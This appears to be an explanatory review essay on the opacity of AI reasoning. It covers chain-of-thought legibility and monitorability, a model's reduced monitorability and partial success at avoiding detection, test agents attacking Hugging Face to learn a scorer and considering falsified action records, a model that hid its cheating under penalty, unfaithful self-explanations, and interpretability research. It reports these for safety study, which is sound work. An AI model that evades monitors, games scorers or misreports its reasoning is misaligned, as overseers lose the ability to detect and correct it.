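The third design feeds the final activations straight back into the first layer instead of choosing a word. If a model as deep as the smallest Gemma took a thousand such steps, it could do about 4.5 million operations in a row before producing anything readable. In the same number of steps, the ordinary version could write a thousand tokens of reasoning, with at most 4,490 operations between one token and the next. The 4.5 million figure assumes that people cannot read the activations, though better tools might let them.

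Readable intermediate text does not always explain a computation. Text diffusion models repeatedly revise a whole draft, and their opaque serial depth is low because people can read every draft. But if one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives 7, the reader learns that the model changed its best guess without learning why.

*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, a follow-up by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found no openly available text-reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. It counts a chain of thought as readable if the model first learned to use words by training on human language, even if later training has garbled the text. This lets a company calculate a model's depth before training it, but it also means that a low figure does not guarantee legible reasoning.

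### Working that people cannot read

When developers reward reasoning models for correct answers, the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the working. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied 14 such models, using another AI model, GPT-4o, to judge legibility. Many drifted into illegible passages before giving a clear answer. When he made a model answer from only the legible parts of its working, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts had been useful.

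A later experiment undermined some of these results. DeepSeek-R1 is freely available, so different companies run their own copies. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated Jose's test of this model with a different company's copy. In both tests, the model answered 100 difficult science questions three times each.

| | Jose's original test | Repeat with another provider |
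|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Of the 60 most illegible answers in the original test, 42 were wrong. This model's gibberish therefore looks more like a sign of a faulty installation than of a method beyond human understanding. Jose replied that he found the criticism convincing and regretted not checking the providers. He thought his results for the Qwen models might be less affected, though he wasn't confident. He also pointed out that illegible text might help a model more than no text, even if legible text would help more.

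His other results were also mixed. When he collected 100 answers to each of 100 questions, the more legible answers were hardly more likely to be correct overall. The test with only the legible parts is hard to interpret too, because a model might do badly with any text with parts missing.

Researchers have since produced strange text on purpose. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, they trained small models on math problems, and several training methods led to high accuracy alongside nonsense tokens. But the text usually also contained a short legible passage that was enough to solve the problem, so the nonsense was probably not a code. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* notes that people have seen illegible reasoning in OpenAI's models but have struggled to reproduce it in open ones, and that AI judges have limited ability to detect it.

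Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which an experimenter paraphrases the chain of thought so that it keeps its meaning for people, then lets the model continue. The model should do about as well as before if it relies only on that meaning, but it will probably do worse if it relies on something in the text that people don't notice, because paraphrasing is likely to destroy it. The unfamiliar wording might also confuse the model, so the experimenter should first give it a little training on the paraphrases.

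### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became less informative

A chain of thought can be easy to read and contain nothing false, yet leave out what a supervisor most needs to know. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo quotes the company as calling the decrease "substantial". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage in which OpenAI describes monitorability as how far a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

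Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. In tests where OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the problem may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. That fits the argument about depth, since only short reasoning can stay out of the text. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, but such a finding is harder to confirm when a model reveals less of its misbehaviour in writing.

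The cause of the decrease is unclear. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra passes information through some of its layers more than once for each token, a technique called looping. If a model runs its whole stack of layers twice for each token, its opaque serial depth doubles. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said monitoring was fragile and getting worse for reasons that don't depend on the design. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of the decrease.

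Raschka points out that looping does not itself suppress written reasoning. Looping may reduce the need for it, but so may making an ordinary model larger. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might use many more loops. Counting loops may also understate the depth of the computation. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* argues that some looped designs could pass results from late loops to early ones through stored activations. The model would still write tokens, but they could be filler while the reasoning happened in the activations.

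### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' written reasoning suggested an explanation other than the obvious one, which is that they were looking for the answers to their test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent each other. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer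 worked.

The attack alone is consistent with either aim, but the chains of thought helped distinguish between them. Other evidence supported the same conclusion, since an agent that already has the answers has little reason to steal them. The agents had shown interest in altering the record of their actions to deceive the scorer, but they didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning. METR isn't sure why. If the agents thought that nobody would score their reasoning, they had less reason to write it for an audience.

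METR's conclusion is tentative. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The model made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. A better account of the motive would not make the attack harmless, since METR found that the agents recognised they were acting outside their task.

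### The case for imperfect reasoning text

In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and dozens of colleagues from AI companies and research institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should study and preserve this source of evidence. They accepted that monitoring chains of thought will miss some misbehaviour, as will every other known method of oversight. On hard tasks, a transformer has to put some of its reasoning into words, and it may also do so on easier ones.

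Two 2025 studies summarised by Brown-Cohen and colleagues support the point about hard tasks. Researchers chose tasks that a model could do well only by writing out its reasoning, then tested whether it could still do them well while hiding something from a monitor. The models had difficulty doing both. Astra's results show that such findings can become outdated as models improve.

Written reasoning that often omits what influenced an answer can still reveal a model's habits, because people can usually read more than one example. Suppose a model mentions a certain kind of hint in 25% of the cases where it uses one, independently each time. The chance that it uses ten hints without mentioning any is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so someone who reads all ten examples will probably notice the habit. If the model mentions only 2% of the hints it uses, that chance is about 82%, and the reader will probably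 miss the habit.

Korbak and colleagues also called the opportunity fragile. Models reason in human language because they first learned to predict human writing, and further training for other purposes can weaken the connection between their reasoning and human language. Training a model to write more acceptable reasoning can do more harm than good. In another 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

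## What can be learned by looking inside

Even if a model stops writing about what it is doing, its computation still has to pass through its activations. Its developers can record all of these numbers, but they then have to work out what the numbers represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that attempts this. One of the field's clearest successes is explaining how a network that only does addition works.

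### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 112 the way a clock adds hours, starting again at 0 after 112, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. Their main network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 8 comes after 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and eventually got nearly all the others right. Nobody knew what procedure the network used, even though anyone could read its weights.

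The researchers found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotating around it. On a clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 7 is 210° and 8 is 240°. They add up to 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is 3 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which give a position on the circle. To add two angles, it uses a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

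cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 7, the cosine is about −0.87 and the sine is −0.5. For 8, the cosine is −0.5 and the sine is about −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. On the clock, 3 gets the top score of 1, 4 gets 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, gets −1.

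With 113 numbers, neighbours on the circle are only about 3.2° apart, so the number next to the right answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network widens this gap by using five circles at once, on which each step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2. Some other wrong answers score higher than −2, but none reaches 5.

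A regular pattern in the activations might be a by-product that does not affect the answer. To test this, Nanda and colleagues changed the network and measured its error on the sums.

| Change to the network | Effect on its error |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with simple formulas for one circle each | Rises by 3% |
| Remove everything except the five circles from the answer scores | Falls by 70% |
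| Let the hidden neurons affect the answer only through the five circles | Falls by 50% |
| Block the neurons' effect through those circles and keep everything else | Becomes worse than that of an even guess |

Removing any one of the five circles from the answer scores also made the error much larger. The second and third results are the most impressive, because the network did slightly better after the researchers removed everything that was irrelevant according to their account.

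This network had learned to add whole numbers by multiplying cosines, a method hardly anyone would use. It was opaque until somebody explained it, but the explanation required no new mathematics, and a reader who remembers some trigonometry can follow it in a few minutes.

### Eight thousand rounds without visible progress

The same network shows how much a test score can leave out. It soon memorised the sums in its training data and scored 100% on them, but its answers to new sums stayed poor. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it quickly became good at new sums too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

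Judged by its outputs, the network seemed to learn nothing for thousands of passes and then suddenly learn to add. Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to check what had happened in between. They tested copies of the network saved at different stages of training, measuring how well each did with only the five circles and how much worse it did without them. The circle method began to form after about 1,400 passes and grew steadily until about 9,400. Scores on new sums jumped only after that, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

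A tester who saw only the answers could not have told whether the network was still purely memorising or had already built most of a general method. But the researchers knew which circles to look for because they had studied the finished network, and they say they cannot yet predict when such a jump will come.

### The same sums by another method

This explanation applies to the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, but other networks can do the same sums differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues changed the design slightly and found networks that use the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint between 7 and 8 is at 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is 3 o'clock again.

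This method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the midpoint between 3 and 9 is the centre, which gives no direction. With 113 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, so the network relies on other circles, where the same two numbers have different positions. On any one circle, its answers are less confident for nearly opposite pairs, whereas a network that adds angles gives equally confident answers for all pairs.

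Some networks used both methods side by side. Even for a task this simple, an explanation of one network may not be true of another, so researchers have to check it for each network.

### Tracing an answer through a language model

Nanda and colleagues did much of their work by hand, and they doubted that it would scale to larger models without automation. In a language model, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic approached this problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Their method works roughly as follows:

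1. They train a second network to imitate part of the model's computation. It uses millions of "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many correspond to something people can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "habit".
2. For a particular prompt, they record which features are active and calculate how much each one adds to the others and to the next word. They include a correction for whatever the imitation gets wrong.
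3. They discard the minor contributions, group similar features and label them by looking at the texts that activate them most.
4. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen the activations that correspond to a feature, and check whether the output changes as expected.

For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The tracing suggested that it first identified the state and then the capital. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model gave "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have responded this way.

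The researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. It used two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. The second finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer must be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schoolbooks explain addition this way, and the model had presumably learned the explanation from such texts, but training on many sums had taught it a different method. Both methods produce the output "95", and the written explanation describes the one the model did not use.

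The features in the last-digit path were also active in tasks that don't look like addition, such as predicting the year of a journal's 36th volume. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Someone who read only the outputs would have had little reason to connect the citation with addition.

In another case, the researchers asked the model for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by five and got 4. Tracing indicated that the model had found the 0.8 by working backwards from the 4 in the hint, but its text would look the same if it had actually calculated the cosine.

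Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in those cases, the method captured only part of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyze. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step, without explaining why.

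A quarter is still enough to settle some arguments. One well-tested example can show that this model does not always add the way it says it does, but showing that it *never* works backwards from a hint would require an account of nearly everything it does, which nobody has.

### What a model can put into words

Lindsey later tested whether a model's statements about its own workings are always borrowed from human writing, as the addition example could suggest, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

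Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, at the strength that worked best. It hardly ever reported a thought when Lindsey had added nothing. The conversation contained no other clue to the concept, so some of its reports depended on its activations.

In the other 80% or so, the model did not report a concept that the researcher knew was in its activations. As with hints in written reasoning, a model's failure to report something is therefore poor evidence that the thing is absent. Lindsey also chose concepts with ordinary names, and a model may be unable to describe internal quantities for which its training text has no word.

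### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Numbers on a circle and the last digits of sums are familiar ideas, even if people don't use them in this way. A stricter test is whether people can learn an idea that a network uses but they don't yet know. Researchers have tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself.

AlphaZero never saw a human game, but some of what it learned resembles human chess knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could calculate the values of many human chess concepts from its activations. This became possible at about the stage of training when its knowledge of openings developed fastest.

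In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players do not have. They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, meaning a list of weights that turns the activations for a position into a single score.

To find such directions, the researchers used AlphaZero's search through possible continuations before each move. They compared the line AlphaZero preferred with lines it had rejected, and looked for a direction that scored higher along the preferred line. Suppose there are only three activations, with values 2, 1 and 5 in the preferred line and 2, 4 and 1 in a rejected one. A direction that counts only the third activation scores 5 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected one. Many directions would separate the two lines, so the researchers favoured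 those that used few activations.

The researchers applied two filters to the results, the first for novelty. They fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games into the network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. In two of the later layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered more directions, which suggested that its play contained something human play did not. They kept only concepts with information specific to AlphaZero's games.

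The second filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers showed examples of the concept to another program that had not learned it. They kept the concept if the program then improved faster at similar positions, since a random direction would not have helped it do so.

In one of the resulting positions, White's queen and rooks are close to a weakened black king. Most players would take a pawn with the rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first rank, to regroup on the other side of the board. This reduces the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say that such ideas are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

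Researchers taught AlphaZero's chess concepts, without labels, to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters first tried puzzles built on the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the study, reported gains of 6 to 42 percentage points.

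This evidence is encouraging but thin. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to improve, there would still have been a one in sixteen chance that all four improved. Each solved so few puzzles that a single extra success could account for the smallest gain. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may come from warming up or from getting used to the program's general style of play. The players' comments add some support, since they appeared to understand and appreciate the plans.

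The filters limit the result even more than the sample does. The researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn from examples, then taught them to players who were likely to be able to grasp them. The players' success shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, contrary to the view that a superhuman network's ideas must be beyond human understanding. It doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn. The search also covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction, and AlphaZero may have others.

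### Understanding that cannot be tested with puzzles

Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the study's senior researchers, now wants to teach people at least some of what other networks have learned. She draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", which covers what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of an article of 30 November, reports that she feels some urgency because she has young children. She wants them to become experts in something and still have the satisfaction of understanding it deeply.

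The article also describes the views of Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen. He thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because he sees the whole goal of physics as understanding everything from first principles. But he thinks that tools, possibly AI tools, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage.

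Kim and Krenn therefore agree more than they first seem to. Both think that networks may contain knowledge that people lack, and want methods to transfer it to people. It is harder to say whether the chess method would work in other fields. According to the article, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they could not fully explain to their colleagues.

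A chess player can show that she has learned something by finding a good move, which a strong engine can confirm within seconds, even if she cannot say how she found it. A physicist who had learned to guess the results of experiments in this way would have a useful skill, but other physicists would still ask for the theory. The grandmasters' gains are evidence that they learned to find better moves, but much weaker evidence that they learned a theory they could explain.

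### New words for machine concepts

One remedy for ideas that are hard to label is to invent new labels. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and networks divide up the world differently, so ordinary words mislead people about what a network represents. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron whose activity matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and they named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write *sentiment* with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that what the neuron represents probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

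They also tried to teach a language model new words. Such a model represents every word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a list for each new word and adjusted only those numbers, leaving the model's weights unchanged, until prompts containing the word had the desired effect. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, another made them more varied, and a third stood for the model's own standard of a good response. People could learn something about that standard by asking for responses that were "good" in this sense and reading them.

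A useful word has to leave out the right amount of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair around one table would hardly ever apply to anything else, while a word like "thing" applies to everything, so it conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues consider a complete account of a network's arithmetic far too detailed and a record of its inputs and outputs not nearly detailed enough.

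They address the objection that people already have enough words because a long description can always replace a new term. They accept that it might, but compare this to living without the word "house" and having to describe one each time. They also address the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts without special effort. They reply that programs such as AlphaGo are moving past human ability, which should widen the gap between machine and human concepts.

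They also concede that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. For example, the words for length and variety changed the model's answers as intended, but a control can work as intended even if nobody has seen inside the machine. The third word is the most relevant to opacity because, in that case, people had to learn from the model. It is unclear how much they can learn by reading the model's preferred responses, since many different standards might favour the same ones.

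### Explanations that fit random networks

Interpretability research has produced many explanations that looked convincing but were wrong or uninformative. A simple check is to apply the same technique to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing for the technique to find.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Some popular methods produced almost the same map after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. These maps had been outlining the objects in the photograph regardless of what the network was doing, and people found the outlines plausible.

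Features of the kind used in tracing have a similar problem. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues extracted features from language models with random weights and had an AI system label them. These features were about as easy to interpret, by the usual automatic measures, as those from trained models. A random network still passes on some of its input's structure, so a feature may respond to a certain word without being part of any useful computation. A good label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is part of one until somebody shows that the feature does something, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California.

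Intervening on a network can still leave doubt about how it works. Nanda and two colleagues extended the work on clock addition to small networks trained to combine rearrangements of, for example, five objects. They proposed a method that the networks use and supported their account with tests. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on the same task, proposed a different method and argued that the earlier evidence had been misleading. Later that year, Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed.

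Wu and colleagues then used their explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, with less work than checking every input. A wrong explanation would have given a poor guarantee, so this is a stricter test than judging whether the explanation is plausible. But it took three teams to explain a very small network whose task they fully understood. Barez and colleagues list false confidence, based on partial or incorrect understanding, as one of the risks of using such methods for safety.

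### Whether finding the mechanism is feasible

Theory also gives reasons to expect difficulty. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network responsible for a certain behaviour. A layer of 512 neurons, like the one in the addition network, has 2⁵¹² or about 10¹⁵⁴ possible subsets, so nobody can try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search are intractable even for simple kinds of network. On standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method solves every case of these versions. For several of them, even finding an approximate answer is intractable.

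These proofs concern the worst case. Nanda and colleagues didn't search through subsets, because a regular pattern in the weights suggested what to look for. Training may often produce such patterns. Adolfi and colleagues also found that a computer can efficiently answer some less ambitious questions. But no one has proved that trained networks are among the easy cases, and Lindsey and colleagues could explain only a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is a reason to think that many are not.

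In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a broader case against the field, arguing that years of effort had produced little of practical use. They thought this was to be expected because large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a society, whose behaviour seldom follows from a short account of their parts. They cautioned against assuming that a model, which can take up a terabyte of storage, can be compressed into something a person can understand.

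Hewitt and colleagues have a similar objection to exhaustive maps. Biologists have mapped every connection between the roughly 300 neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map alone has not enabled them to understand how the worm works.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still favor looking inside models, but they prefer to start from the top. They would find the overall pattern of activations that goes with something like honesty and then measure or strengthen it, as meteorologists study storms rather than molecules. A probe that ranks correct answers above the ones a model gives also works at this level, and it has revealed knowledge that the outputs did not contain, without anyone tracing a circuit.

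Defenders of detailed work can reply that researchers can answer one question about a model without compressing the whole model. Biology is as messy as the weather, yet biologists have learned how particular drugs block particular enzymes. Lindsey and colleagues make the same comparison in the title of their study. The reply is sound for questions such as how a model adds 36 and 59, but weaker for the questions that matter most in safety, many of which are about whether a model would do something in any of a huge range of situations.

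### A negative result from an imperfect tool

Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on the addition network and now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has become more cautious. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that the field was unlikely to produce a test that could rule out hidden aims in a highly capable model. Existing tools miss part of what a network represents and make errors in the rest, so finding no sign of deception doesn't prove there is none.

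Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an internal test would detect such an aim 60% of the time and never give a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4%, which is useful but well short of certainty. If a second test with the same accuracy also finds nothing, the chance falls to under 2%, provided the two tests fail independently. They may not if both rely on the same assumptions about how networks store information.

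Nanda reaches a similar conclusion. He regards interpretability as one of several layers of defence, alongside behavioural tests and the monitoring of written reasoning, and doubts that any of them will be highly reliable alone. His team had reported in 2025 that the kind of features used for tracing were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and had decided to work less on such features.

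An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of what access to a model's internals can add. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it had learned that scoring programs rewarded, even when this made its answers worse. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes where chocolate didn't belong. Four teams who did not know about this aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

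The comparison included only four teams, and it doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability because the successful teams could also search the training data. The experimenters had planted an aim that people can easily describe. An aim that people could describe only with one of Hewitt's new words might have been much harder to recognise, even with access to every activation.

Barez and colleagues define the "interpretability gap" as the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. When Lindsey and colleagues studied a small model in 2025, analyzing how it handled a prompt of a few dozen words took hours. Developers have since released much larger models that work on a single task for hours, and people cannot keep up with them by reading features one at a time.

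Many researchers therefore want AI systems to do more of the interpretation, as Krenn also suggests for physics. One opaque system would then be explaining another. People could still test an explanation by using it to predict the effect of an intervention on the original network, then carrying out that intervention. They would not have to trust the system that wrote the explanation, but somebody would have to choose the tests, and a model with many thousands of mechanisms would need a great many tests.
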